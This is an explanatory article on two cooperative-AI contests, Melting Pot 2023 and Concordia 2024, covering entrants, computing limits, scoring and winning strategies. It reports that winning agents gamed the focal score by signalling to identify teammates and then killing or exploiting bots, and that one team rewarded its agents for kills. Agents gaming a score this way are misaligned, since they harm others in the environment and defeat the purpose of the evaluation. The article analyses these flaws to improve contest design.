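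The 672 figure is also close to "over 600 participants", so someone may have mistaken a count of people for a count of submissions. If it is the number of submissions, the 73 teams averaged about nine each over eleven weeks, though they could have made two a day.

The number of teams then fell sharply when hidden tests began. For ten days, teams could submit agents and see their average score on 12 hidden scenarios, but only 23 did. Twenty-three teams also chose up to three of their submissions for the final, which used 51 hidden scenarios. Under AIcrowd's instructions, the organisers would choose for any team that didn't, but the final still had only 23 teams. So about fifty teams never had their agents tested on the full hidden set. Some of those teams had probably given up because their scores were poor. If so, the finalists' results make the entrants as a whole look better than they were.

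The 2024 contest had about a third as many participants as the first, but two more final teams. The drop in participants may therefore mainly mean that fewer people signed up out of curiosity. The 2024 contest also ran on Codabench, another site for hosting machine learning contests, which may have counted participants differently.

The foundation calls the 878 submissions in 2024 "attempts", which presumably include failures, so the figure doesn't show that the smaller contest was busier. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, reports 878 submissions without that qualification. Smith and colleagues rank 26 agents, although only 25 teams reached the final, because they include a baseline called the rational agent.

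The organisers first planned to close submissions on 10 November in 2023 and on 31 October in 2024, but extended both deadlines by about a week or two. During the first contest, they raised the maximum team size from five to ten and removed videos of submitted agents from the public leaderboard so that teams couldn't copy the behaviour of each other's agents.

### Who they were

Trivedi and colleagues describe the 2023 entrants only in general terms, as a mix of independent researchers, academic groups and people in industry, some of them new to the field. Smith and colleagues give more detail for 2024, listing the affiliations of 70 people who answered a survey or made notable contributions.

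The largest group on the list, with 22 people, is "independent". The University of Toronto and the Vector Institute together have six people, as does the Communication University of China. University College London and the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia have four each, and three people from Bancolombia, a Colombian bank, entered with the Andes group. Others came from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Peking University, King's College London and the US Army's research laboratory. Two were from Apart Research, which co-organised the hackathon. Nobody on the list gives a leading AI company as their employer.

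The "independent" label is unreliable, because it includes Taehun Cha, whose agent won the contest and whom the foundation describes as a PhD candidate at Korea University. The list also leaves out well over half of the 197 participants, and people who dropped out early were probably less likely to appear on it. It still shows that the contest reached people well beyond the institutions that organised it, which is some evidence of success if the main aim was to build a community. The number of them still working on cooperation a year or two later would be better evidence.

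### The shortage of computing power

In the 2023 contest, teams trained agents on their own machines, and AIcrowd then ran the finished agents on its servers. To reduce the computing power needed for training, the organisers supplied code that shrank each agent's view from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, and they found no significant difference in performance. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* credits this change with increasing participation among academic labs and independent researchers. That seems plausible, though nobody knows how many would have entered without it.

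In 2024, teams submitted only a scaffold, and the organisers ran every entry on the same language model. They chose Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, after comparing it with Llama and Mistral models and concluding that it performed best for its cost. They also limited how many times an agent could call the model at each step. Smith and colleagues say that using one model stopped richer teams from buying an advantage, made the contest more accessible, and meant that differences in score couldn't come from differences between models.

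Smith and colleagues surveyed the entrants afterwards. Of the 20 responding teams that had submitted final agents, 14 felt constrained by limited computing resources and six said they had enough. The shortage affected how much teams could test their agents, try other models and run their own practice leaderboards. Nobody had to train a model, but testing an agent meant simulating a whole social situation, in which the other characters and the software that narrates events also call a language model.

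The figure of fourteen depends on how the researchers classified open-ended comments. It also excludes teams that dropped out before the final, some perhaps because they couldn't afford to continue. Still, it is odd that most of the responding teams were short of computing power when the contest apparently gave out only two-thirds of the credits it had offered. The eligibility rules may have excluded some of them, and others may not have realised how much they needed until after the October deadline.

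Teams also complained about errors in the tutorials, incomplete logs, a change to the evaluation model partway through the contest, and difficulty reproducing the official evaluation at home. Money wouldn't have solved all of these problems. The foundation acknowledges that running a contest on software that was still changing was hard.

These problems may have favoured experienced programmers. Teams that rated themselves as more skilled with open-source code tended to finish much higher. The correlation between skill and rank was −0.95, which is negative because the best rank is 1. For self-rated knowledge of game theory, the correlation with rank was +0.20, so teams that rated themselves higher finished slightly lower, if anything. The exact figures don't mean much because they come from self-ratings by a small group, but they suggest that a team's score may have depended partly on how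 well it coped with unfamiliar software.

### Contests beside research grants

The contests were a small part of what the foundation paid for. The Melting Pot contest grant is the second smallest of the nine awards in US dollars on the foundation's grant list up to December 2024. The two largest, $500,000 each, went to Carnegie Mellon for a new laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI and to Stanford for research on how people judge helping and hindering. The foundation also gave the University of Michigan $347,424, more than two and a half times the contest grant, to develop better measures of how cooperative AI agents are.

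Several grants went to people who advised the contests. Vincent Conitzer, an adviser in 2023, received the Carnegie Mellon grant. Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000 to study cooperation and negotiation in language models. Jaques advised both contests, and Levine advised the second.

The gap was larger in 2024. Tilli reports £657,000 in new grants that year, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* attributes to three proposals. The contest's prizes, travel grants and computing support came to at most $53,000. This comparison makes the contest look more cost-effective than it was because it leaves out staff time, but it's easy to see why a foundation that wanted more people in the field would hold a contest.

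The foundation later gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring AI systems' ability to coerce, including skills useful for both coercion and cooperation. This grant addresses the harder part of differential progress. Neither contest had a separate ranking for the ability to coerce.

The foundation doesn't appear to have announced another contest since Concordia, and its blog lists none up to September 2026. That June, it launched a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents.

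In July 2026 the foundation published *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, an essay by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld on how to design such contests. Prizes for rank give entrants a reason to harm rivals even when doing so earns them no points, because a rival who loses points may fall below them. Teams couldn't harm one another this way in the 2023 contest, where entries played only with the organisers' bots, but in 2024 the best agents played one another in the last round.

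Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, having each agent play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own. An agent then gains nothing by lowering an opponent's score. But each agent also meets fewer opponents, so its score is less reliable. With 40 entrants, each would meet about 20 opponents instead of 39. In the last round of the Concordia contest, which had six agents, each would have met only three others.

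## What won the 2023 Melting Pot contest, and how?

Agents that followed hand-written rules won the 2023 contest, although the organisers had designed it for agents that learn. The winning agents had a separate set of rules for each of four games. In two of the games, they began with agreed movements that let them recognise one another. In one of those two, they then attacked the players who didn't make them.

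### Four games

Trivedi and colleagues wanted games that were varied, solvable and dependent on different kinds of cooperation, and they picked four of the suite's more than fifty. One was Clean Up, the seven-player game about the polluted river.

Another was Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, where eight players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they meet. The contest used the 2022 version, in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 4. After each encounter, both players leave the game for 50 steps and come back with one token of each kind.

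In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players share 348 berry plants in three colours. According to Agapiou and colleagues, an unripe berry's chance of ripening on each step is five in a million multiplied by the number of plants of its colour. That chance is 0.00058 with 116 plants of each colour and 0.00174, three times as high, if all the plants are one colour. A player gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. If players eat whatever ripens, then in the time an even mix gives each player an average of 1.33, a single colour would give 6 to those who prefer it and 3 to those who don't. Everyone gains from settling on one colour, but eight players prefer red and eight prefer green, and planting takes time that a player could spend eating. Players can also zap each other, and a player hit a second time within 50 steps loses 10.

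Territory: Rooms has nine players, who start in separate rooms and earn rewards by painting walls in their own colour. Once the paint has dried, a wall gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step. Two hits from a zapping beam permanently destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode. A removed player's walls become free for others to claim. If all the players stay in their rooms, they all receive steady rewards. But a player who leaves to invade a neighbour gives the others a reason to invade the empty room, so one attack can lead to wider fighting.

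### Three rounds of tests

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Teams could use the public scenarios however they liked, including to train against the bots in them. For the practice phase, the organisers randomly picked three scenarios per game from the 51 they later used in the final, so teams could already compare versions of their agents on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios before the final began.

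As in the earlier experiments, the organisers rescaled the result of each scenario:

s = (R − W) / (B − W)

R is the entry's focal per-capita return, and W and B are the worst and best returns of the baselines in Melting Pot 2.0. If the baselines range from 20 to 120 and an entry earns 145, it scores 1.25. According to the contest page (AIcrowd, 2023), the organisers averaged these scores within each game and then across the four games, so that Clean Up, with nine of the 22 public scenarios, would count no more than the others. A final score of 1.0 therefore means that an entry matched the best published baseline on average. This is a little harder than matching any single algorithm, because the best baseline can be a different algorithm in each scenario.

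Eight of the 23 final teams scored above 1.0. The 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped, so luck probably had little effect on their order. The order also held when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarter of the episodes, although the teams' scores were then much closer. Neither check addresses the choice of games, and a score in a single game could rise far above 1. An entry that scored 2.5, 1.7, 0.4 and 0.4 in the four games would average 1.25 and beat one that scored 1.1 in all of them.

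### The winning rules

The winning team called itself Marlshmallows. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes its rules, and the code is public.

In Territory: Rooms, each of the team's agents starts with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of its claiming beam, which paints walls at a distance. If a neighbour does the same, the agent treats it as a teammate, and otherwise as a bot. An agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the team added a greeting for later meetings, in which two teammates each fire the claiming beam when they first see each other. The agents use this beam only as a signal and have only eight others to greet, so any player that fires it more than eight times must also be a bot.

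The agents then take any unclaimed walls they can reach, along with walls that belong to bots. From step 70 they break into other rooms to find more. If they can reach a bot, they try to get it within range of their zapping beam while staying out of its range. They also watch for the bot to fire, because it then can't fire again for a while. An injured agent runs as far as it can from the bots in view.

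In Clean Up, the agents begin with a more peaceful version of the same trick, walking to the west wall and standing side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others pick apples for the rest of the episode. A cleaner leaves to pick apples if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has recently seen enough other players in the water. The threshold is two players for one cleaner and three for the other, so they don't both leave at once. A cleaner returns to the river when it has seen no apples for three steps.

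Lining up first was quite a good answer to Melting Pot's independent draws, which are meant to penalise a fixed division of labour. It let the Marlshmallows agents see who was there and divide the work after the draw, but only among players who knew about the wall.

In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents eat the nearest ripe berry or, if there isn't one, replant the nearest berry that isn't red. They zap any green player within range. A player takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, so the agents are zapping those who have been planting the rival crop.

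In the prisoner's dilemma, the winning entry's agents had no way to recognise each other and defected by default, even against each other. They picked up red tokens, which stand for "defect", if they could see any, and green ones otherwise. If two of them met after each had added two red tokens to the one of each colour it started with, each would be 75% committed to defecting and would get about 1.69. With two green tokens instead, each would get about 2.69. Half of the public scenarios in this game also contained bots that cooperate until someone has defected against them one to three times, and then defect for the rest of the episode. Defecting by default apparently hurt the winner's results, because Trivedi and colleagues estimate that it had the least ability in this game of the eight entries they studied most closely.

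Another leading team, monkey_king, also wrote rules by hand. In Clean Up, its agents formed a line and took jobs according to how many agents had turned up. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated at first and defected only after others had repeatedly defected against them. In Territory, they guarded their own rooms and retaliated against intruders at first, but after step 200 they invaded rooms whose walls were mostly unclaimed.

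### Entries that learned

Three students at Xiamen University took second place with agents that combined learning and preset rules. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, describe how they labelled images from 1,000 steps of play and trained a network to recognise what was in each square. A second network, with a memory, then estimated the value of each possible action. To train it, they used value decomposition, which treats the team's total reward as a sum of contributions:

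Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Here Qᵢ is the estimated value of agent i's action, given what that agent has seen and done. Training adjusts the individual estimates until their sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent can then act on its own estimate, without seeing what the others see. The method is one response to the lazy agent problem that shared rewards can cause.

In three of the games, the students also trained their agents alongside a few simple bots, to make the agents less dependent on one another. Their agents did especially well in Clean Up, where the preset rules played almost no part.

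But this team also wanted its agents to recognise each other. In Territory, the agents began by painting only the middle of each of the four surrounding walls, and treated players who did the same as teammates. They then tried to take over everyone else's territory. In Allelopathic Harvest, teammates were meant to turn themselves blue, an unpopular colour, once the field was uniform. The students had mixed up the codes for red and blue, noticed only on the last day, and did badly in that game.

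The team Tess-v1 relied on reward shaping, giving agents extra rewards during training for behaviour that the designer thinks will help. In Clean Up, whenever any agent ate an apple, the team rewarded the agents that had cleaned during the previous ten steps. This linked cleaning to its benefit more closely than the game's own reward does. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent got 1 for picking up a "cooperate" token and 30 for an encounter in which it cooperated. In Territory, it got 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another player.

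MeltingTeam used fairly standard learning algorithms with PopArt, the reward-adjusting component from the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines. In Territory, the team first trained one agent among eight idle players so that it would learn to explore, then added a second learner and later a third or fourth. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team thought the ideal agent would cooperate with teammates and defect against bots. They couldn't find a good way to distinguish teammates from bots using images, so they trained agents to cooperate with everyone, which gave a higher focal return than always defecting.

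The appendix describes five leading entries in detail. Three of them used signals or formations to identify their own agents, and MeltingTeam wanted to but did not. These teams used quite different methods, so their shared interest in recognizing their own agents probably came from the scoring rule.

### What the score rewarded

The organisers expected that agents would have to cooperate to get a high per-capita return (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Contest*, 2023). But Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background population with poor returns. The problem was worst among entries with hand-written rules.

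In one example from Territory, two focal agents share the map with a single bot. The agents kill the bot and then divide the territory peacefully, cooperating only with each other.

An invented example shows how the contest score can rise in such a case while total welfare falls. Suppose two focal agents and one bot own 20 walls each, and each wall earns its owner 0.01 per step. Each of them earns 200 over 1,000 steps. Now suppose the agents break through six walls to reach the bot, kill it at the start and split the remaining 54 walls.

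| | Peace | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each focal agent | 200 | 270 |
| The bot | 200 | 0 |
| Focal per-capita return | 200 | 270 |
| Total welfare | 600 | 540 |
| Contest score, if the baselines range from 100 to 250 | 0.67 | 1.13 |

The attack raises the entry from well below the best baseline to well above it and cuts the players' combined income by a tenth. The total falls only because the agents destroyed some walls. If they had got in without breaking any, each would have earned 300 and the total would have stayed at 600. Ranking entries by total welfare would therefore have discouraged damage to the walls but not the killing. The harm is much clearer in the bot's own return, which drops from 200 to nothing.

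The choice of scenarios probably made matters worse. In the four public scenarios for Territory: Rooms, the bots either were aggressors or did nothing, so an agent that attacked every stranger could do well against both. In their notes on a map full of idle bots, Agapiou and colleagues themselves call it rational to claim a very large share of the walls, or even all of them after zapping out the competition. For a related game, Territory: Inside Out, they had made bots that mostly tolerate their neighbours, but none of these appeared in the public scenarios for Rooms. Entrants who practised on the public set therefore had little reason to build agents that could coexist with peaceful strangers.

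Recognition didn't always lead to violence. In one Clean Up scenario, a bot cleaned if it saw somebody else cleaning. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, started cleaning so that the bot would join in, and then went off to eat apples, leaving the bot to do the work. The organisers don't regard this as necessarily antisocial, and the extra apples might benefit everyone.

The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others. The organisers suspect that these teams had fitted their agents too closely to particular games.

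### Estimating abilities from scores

An average score doesn't show whether an entry won because it cooperated well or because it navigated the map efficiently. To separate such explanations, the organisers used measurement layouts, statistical models that infer an agent's abilities from its scores on tasks with known demands. A person first labels each scenario with what it requires, such as defending oneself or adapting to a majority of strangers. The model then estimates the set of abilities that best explains the pattern of scores.

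Trivedi and colleagues labelled the scenarios with 16 such tags. For their own models they used four of these (resident, visitor, defence and flexibility) and the identity of the four games. Leaving out a term for noise, the model's predicted score is

σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂) × …, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each a is one of the entry's abilities and each d is the scenario's demand for it. If one ability exceeds its demand by 2 and another only equals its demand, the two factors are 0.88 and 0.5, and the prediction is 0.44. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

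The winning entry scored well on visiting, defence and flexibility, despite a poor result in the prisoner's dilemma. An entry from team 11, one of the weaker teams, had the highest estimated ability of the eight in Allelopathic Harvest.

To check the models, the researchers held back a tenth of the data, predicted the missing scores, and repeated this three times. They compared the layouts with a simple average of each entry's other scores and with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The table gives the mean squared errors for scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

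| | Simple average | Measurement layout | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Team 6 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Team 11 | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Mean of all eight entries | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

(The means here come from the eight published rows. The report prints 0.042, 0.025 and 0.012, which don't match them.)

The layouts roughly halve the error of the simple average. XGBoost roughly halves it again but doesn't produce a readable profile of abilities. In more familiar terms, the layouts reduce a typical error from about 0.23 to about 0.16, which is useful but not very precise. Nearly half of the total improvement comes from team 11, and each test used only about five of an entry's 51 scenarios.

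Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Beyond the high score*, using a layout that focuses on prosocial abilities. They included 26 submissions, though the organisers had run the eight weakest for only 20 episodes per scenario. When tags always appeared together, as teaching and sanctioning did, they kept only one, because no model could separate their effects. They also dropped tags that weren't associated with lower scores, because a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven tags remained, including reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following.

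In this version, each entry has a probability of meeting each demand, and a "base chance" that replaces this probability when the demand is absent. The model again multiplies the factors. For example, a scenario might demand only reciprocity, leaving the other six demands absent. If entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.6, the model predicts 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or 0.44. If entry B has a base chance of 0.85 and a reciprocity of 0.9, the model predicts 0.85⁶ × 0.9, or 0.34. A's prediction is higher even though B is better at the only ability the scenario demands.

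In the contest, higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones did better on reciprocity, convention following or treating newcomers well. Tešić and colleagues think the leaders may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial abilities.

That is plausible given what the winning agents did, but the model provides only modest support for it. Most of the factors in a typical prediction are base chances, so an entry with high scores will tend to get a high base chance whatever the reason for its success. The researchers also left the identity of the games out of the model, so an entry that was only good at Territory could look generally competent, or good at whichever abilities the Territory scenarios required.

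Leaving out the games may also have weakened the predictions. The first layout had beaten the simple average by the most for Team 11's entry. In the second study, that entry was one of two for which the layout did no better than the average. The researchers compared ability profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

### What the organisers would change

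One of the three lessons Trivedi and colleagues drew was that hand-written agents exploited the focal score more than learning agents did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't take advantage of the difference between teammates and bots, and hadn't accounted for people who would directly program their agents to treat the two differently. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) didn't prevent this, since entrants could design their agents however they liked.

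Banning hand-written rules probably wouldn't have solved the problem. The second-placed team added a recognition routine to a learning agent, and Tess-v1 rewarded its agents for killing. The organisers think rules did well partly because the games were easy to understand, so a programmer could watch an agent fail, adjust a line and try again. More complicated games might have favoured learning, but learning agents would still have been pursuing the same score.

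The organisers also concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately. The margin of victory would then not count, so a team couldn't offset failures in other games by winning one by a huge margin. They added that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones and that more varied tests would have helped.

Their remaining lesson is to use several measures of social welfare. This addresses the killing most directly, if one of the measures is the background population's return. Melting Pot's designers proposed that measure in 2021, and the organisers had the data to calculate it, but it didn't affect the ranking.

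### Did the contest advance the field?

The organisers say the contest led to progress, and their main evidence is that eight teams beat the best baseline. Besides hand-written rules, the successful approaches included value decomposition, reward shaping, and a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Learning agents can therefore do better in these games than published results had suggested, even among unfamiliar bots.

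The baselines weren't especially strong. Agapiou and colleagues had used the same settings for more than fifty games, without careful tuning, and described the results as a reasonable rough estimate of how off-the-shelf methods perform. The entrants spent weeks on four games and could study 22 of the scenarios, so it would have been surprising if none of them had beaten the baselines. A high focal return also doesn't show that an agent was more cooperative.

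Some of the technical work may be more useful than the ranking. Tess-v1's delayed reward for cleaning and MeltingTeam's gradual training in Territory are specific remedies for known problems, and others can test them. MeltingTeam also reported that training against the public bots was slow and didn't help much, and that switching between scenarios from one episode to the next made learning unstable.

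The contest also exposed a weakness in the test that the earlier experiments had missed. The 2021 and 2022 baselines were general learning algorithms that weren't designed to look for copies of themselves. Entrants trying to win showed how much an agent could gain by doing so. The organisers planned to apply what they had learned to the Concordia contest the following year.

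## How does Concordia turn a social situation into a scored contest?

In Concordia, a program called the game master describes the world to the agents and determines the results of their actions, usually by prompting a language model. Melting Pot uses fixed code to determine what happens when an agent fires a beam or eats an apple, but that wouldn't work for Concordia, where agents can attempt anything they can put into a sentence, from buying a friend a drink to calling a strike. The name "game master" comes from table-top role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player tells the story and the others say what their characters try to do.

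*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a library of reusable code for social science and for testing apps and other digital services with simulated users. Its examples include a small-town election with a smear campaign and a dispute over damaged property. To hold a contest, the organisers also needed situations with pay-offs, strangers for the agents to meet, and rules for entrants.

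### One turn

The game master tracks the state of the world, tells agents what they can observe, decides what their attempted actions achieve, and resolves conflicts between them. An experimenter can also have it keep exact records of chosen quantities, such as money or votes, which Vezhnevets and colleagues call grounded variables. These records limit what the language model can make up.

Suppose Alice has 30 coins and Bob is selling a bicycle for 50. A turn might go as follows:

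1. The game master sends Alice an observation in plain English: "Bob offers Alice his bicycle for 50 coins." Alice's long-term memory stores it.
2. Alice's components, which are the parts of her scaffold, update their notes. One summarises recent events, another recalls that somebody stole her old bicycle, and a third revises her plan for the day.
3. The scaffold joins these notes into one text, adds a question about what Alice does next, and sends it to the language model. The model replies, "Alice pays Bob 50 coins for the bicycle."
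4. The game master treats this as an attempt. Its records show that Alice has only 30 coins, so it rejects the payment and writes an event statement: "Alice finds that she is 20 coins short."
5. The game master stores the event, updates any quantities that have changed, and tells the characters who were there. Carol, who is across town, hears nothing.

The agent's decision and the game master's have nearly the same form:

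a ~ p(· | f(z))

e ~ p(· | g(w), a)

- p is the language model, and ~ means that it draws its text at random, with likelier continuations coming up more often.
- z is the current text of the agent's components, and f is the code that turns it into a prompt.
- a is the action the agent attempts.
- w is the current text of the game master's own components, and g is the code that turns it into a prompt.
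- e is the event statement.

Both steps involve chance, so the same agent can get different results in the same scene. An agent may also do well because the game master happened to interpret its words favourably. Exact records prevent this for money or votes, but not for outcomes that depend on the game master's judgement.

### What goes into a character

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent can't go through all its memories before every decision. Its components pick out what matters. Some retrieve memories, some prompt the model to summarise or reason about them, and some use ordinary code. For example, a hunger component could add up the calories a character has eaten and check how long ago the last meal was.

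Vezhnevets and colleagues took their basic character design from James March and Johan Olsen, who argued that people act as though they were answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what would someone like me do here? A character built this way looks for a fitting action and doesn't calculate which one would benefit it most. That suits a simulation of ordinary people better than a contest for points. The organisers' starter notebook is named after the three questions, but entrants could replace them with whatever they liked.

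*Concordia Contest Neurips 2024* (2025) is one entrant's description of their agent's code. The agent gets a summary of the past 24 hours and its ten most relevant memories. One component, labelled "Paranoia/Truth", holds advice on negotiation, such as how to build rapport and what to do when talks stall. Other components track each character's reputation and check whether anyone is behaving out of character. The agent then lists its options and picks the best one for its goals, which restores some of the calculation that the three questions leave out.

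The contest ran on version 1.8.9 of Concordia. Google DeepMind has since released version 2, and *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes it. In version 2, characters and game masters are both entities, which are named containers for components. An entity can also stand for a group, such as a company or a court.

The software makes two main calls on an entity, "observe" and "act". When it calls "act", the context components supply information. For example, a self-reflection component prompts the model to describe what kind of person the character is and passes on the answer. Exactly one acting component then uses all of this information to choose an action. A researcher can therefore replace the acting component, keep the character's memory and personality the same, and see how much difference the change makes.

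Version 2 also has separate "engines" for different kinds of interaction. Characters can take turns, as in a conversation; act at the same time, as in a market where bids are simultaneous; or act whenever they like, as on social media. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0* adds that clocks are now optional and that users can easily save a simulation's state. A designer can let the game master improvise, hold it to hard-coded rules, or mix the two in one simulation.

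### Five situations

A contest needs characters to reach a decision that can be scored, but in open-ended conversation they may never reach one. Concordia can prevent this by dividing a simulation into scenes. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), which uses Concordia to simulate laboratory experiments, explains that each scene fixes the place, the characters available and any events that must happen. Characters can still say what they like, but the experimenter controls when each scene begins and what it is about.

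The contest had five substrates:

| Substrate | Situation | What makes cooperation hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk about strategy, then commit to moves in a series of small games | A contestant can promise to cooperate and then defect |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose which pub to go to | They like different pubs, and a pub may close without all of them knowing |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants in Fruitville bargain over several rounds | Each wants a better price, but pushing too hard can lose the deal |
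| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike or work, over several days | A strike needs enough people, and each striker gives up wages |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Both must contribute, and the elders must also satisfy their own villagers |

The small games in Reality Show are the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, so each does best by cooperating if the other does too. A player may still fail to cooperate out of mistrust, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player gains by betraying someone who cooperates. An agent therefore has to work out which game it is in before it can judge how far to trust a promise.

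Pub Coordination has the least conflict of the five. Smith and colleagues say it has no explicit conflict, only a tension between what a person prefers and what the group can agree on. State Formation is more complicated because an agent has to negotiate with the other village and within its own at the same time. In one run, an elder, Ella, wanted an alliance with Logan, from the other village, and told Victoria, "I need your support to ensure its success." An agent that is good at diplomacy but ignores people like Victoria could agree a treaty that its own village won't honour.

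*The Concordia Contest* (NeurIPS) lists the skills the organisers hoped to test: promise-keeping, negotiation, reciprocity, reputation, partner choice, compromise and sanctioning. Each team had to enter a single agent for all the scenarios, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The 2023 winners had written different rules for each game, so this requirement looks like a stricter test of general ability. But the requirement alone doesn't stop a scaffold from checking whether the text mentions a strike or a pub and choosing its instructions accordingly.

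### Selling bruised apples

In one Haggling run, an entry called shuqing_bossy played Maeve Parsnipvale, who was trying to sell bruised apples to another merchant, Linnea. Before each of Maeve's lines, the language model would have been given a text that covered, in some form, who Maeve is, what she remembers, what state the apples are in and what Linnea has just said. It could then reply with anything Maeve might say or do, such as lowering the price, praising the apples, asking about Linnea's customers or refusing to go on.

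Maeve first admitted that the apples were bruised and suggested they would "make a delicious pie". She said she had paid two coins for each apple and would sell them for one and a half. When Linnea offered one, Maeve said this was a bit low and proposed one and a quarter. They eventually made a deal.

Smith and colleagues asked a language model to describe the agents' behaviour, and it credited Maeve with "adaptability, patience, and cooperative intent". Yet if she was telling the truth about the two coins, she was selling at a loss. (She may have been bluffing, since a seller has every reason to exaggerate what the goods cost.)

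Smith and colleagues don't print the pay-offs that determine the points, so these numbers are invented. Suppose Maeve really paid two coins per apple, Linnea can resell each one for three, and the price can range from one coin to three. Maeve earns the price minus 2, and Linnea earns 3 minus the price. To compare agents across scenarios, the researchers rescaled raw scores so that the lowest possible result was 0 and the highest was 1. Maeve's lowest possible result, −1, would become 0, and her highest, 1, would stay 1.

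| Outcome | Maeve | Linnea | Total | Maeve's rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Sale at 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Any sale creates one coin of value per apple, and the price only determines who gets it. Maeve would score the same at either price if the contest rewarded agreement, but if it rewarded her own profit, she would score higher by not selling than by selling at 1.25.

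The rescaling also differs from the one used in 2023, when organisers compared entries with the best published baseline and a score could go far above 1. Scaling by theoretical limits prevents an agent from making up for failures elsewhere with one enormous result. But an agent can't reach some of the top scores against a sensible partner. Maeve gets a 1 only if Linnea pays three coins and gains nothing, so a low average in Haggling doesn't necessarily mean that agents bargained badly.

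The software has to turn the conversation into numbers before it can do any of this arithmetic. In another run, a buyer called Ivy offered "three coins and seven pence", although the other quoted offers are all in coins. Smith and colleagues say that each environment had a reward model, based on a language model, that assigned scores according to the events the game master described. A mistake by either the game master or the reward model could therefore change an agent's score.

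### Choosing company in which cooperation pays

The organisers wanted "cooperation-eliciting" scenarios, in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. They first sorted the possible strategies in each substrate into cooperative and non-cooperative. Smith and colleagues credit this approach to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1973 analysed choices between two options, such as whether to wear a helmet in hockey, where each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way.

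Classifying strategies as cooperative or uncooperative in advance avoids the old problem of comparing different people's welfare. There is no agreed way to compare one person's evening in a favourite pub with another's extra coin of profit, but once cooperation is defined, anyone can count how many people cooperated. The count depends heavily on that definition, though. In the strike, the workers cooperate with one another at the boss's expense, so calling this cooperation means leaving out the boss's losses. In Haggling, a merchant can make a deal that leaves the other side almost nothing, and the designers have to decide whether that counts as cooperation.

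Whether an agent benefits from cooperating also depends on the background population. The organisers based their characters on familiar types, including naive altruists, stubborn people and conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do. To see why the mix matters, suppose five workers each earn 2 coins a day and lose that day's wage if they strike. If at least three strike, the boss makes a concession worth 6 coins that day to every worker, including those who stayed at work.

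If exactly two others are striking, joining them raises a worker's income from 2 to 6. In every other case, the worker earns 2 more by staying at work, because the strike will either fail anyway or succeed anyway. Over five days, an agent would earn the following:

| The other four workers | Agent always strikes | Agent always works |
|---|---|---|
| All always strike | 30 | 40 |
| None ever strikes | 0 | 10 |
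| Two always strike and two never do | 30 | 10 |
| All strike until somebody works during a strike, then work | 30 | 16 |

Only the last two groups make striking the better choice. Among four naive altruists, the agent earns most by letting them do the striking. The designers therefore have to choose the right numbers as well as the right personalities to make a scenario cooperation-eliciting. The conditional cooperators also make the test more social, because the agent can't tell from the pay-offs alone that they will stop striking if it lets them down, so it has to ask them or guess from what they say.

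In some of the final scenarios, the organisers included people who weren't inclined to cooperate, to test whether agents could recognise this and avoid being exploited. They asked entrants to find and carry out cooperative strategies "while minimizing irrational losses". This seems sensible, but a high score in these scenarios may show that an agent protected itself well rather than that it cooperated.

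### Two descriptions of the score

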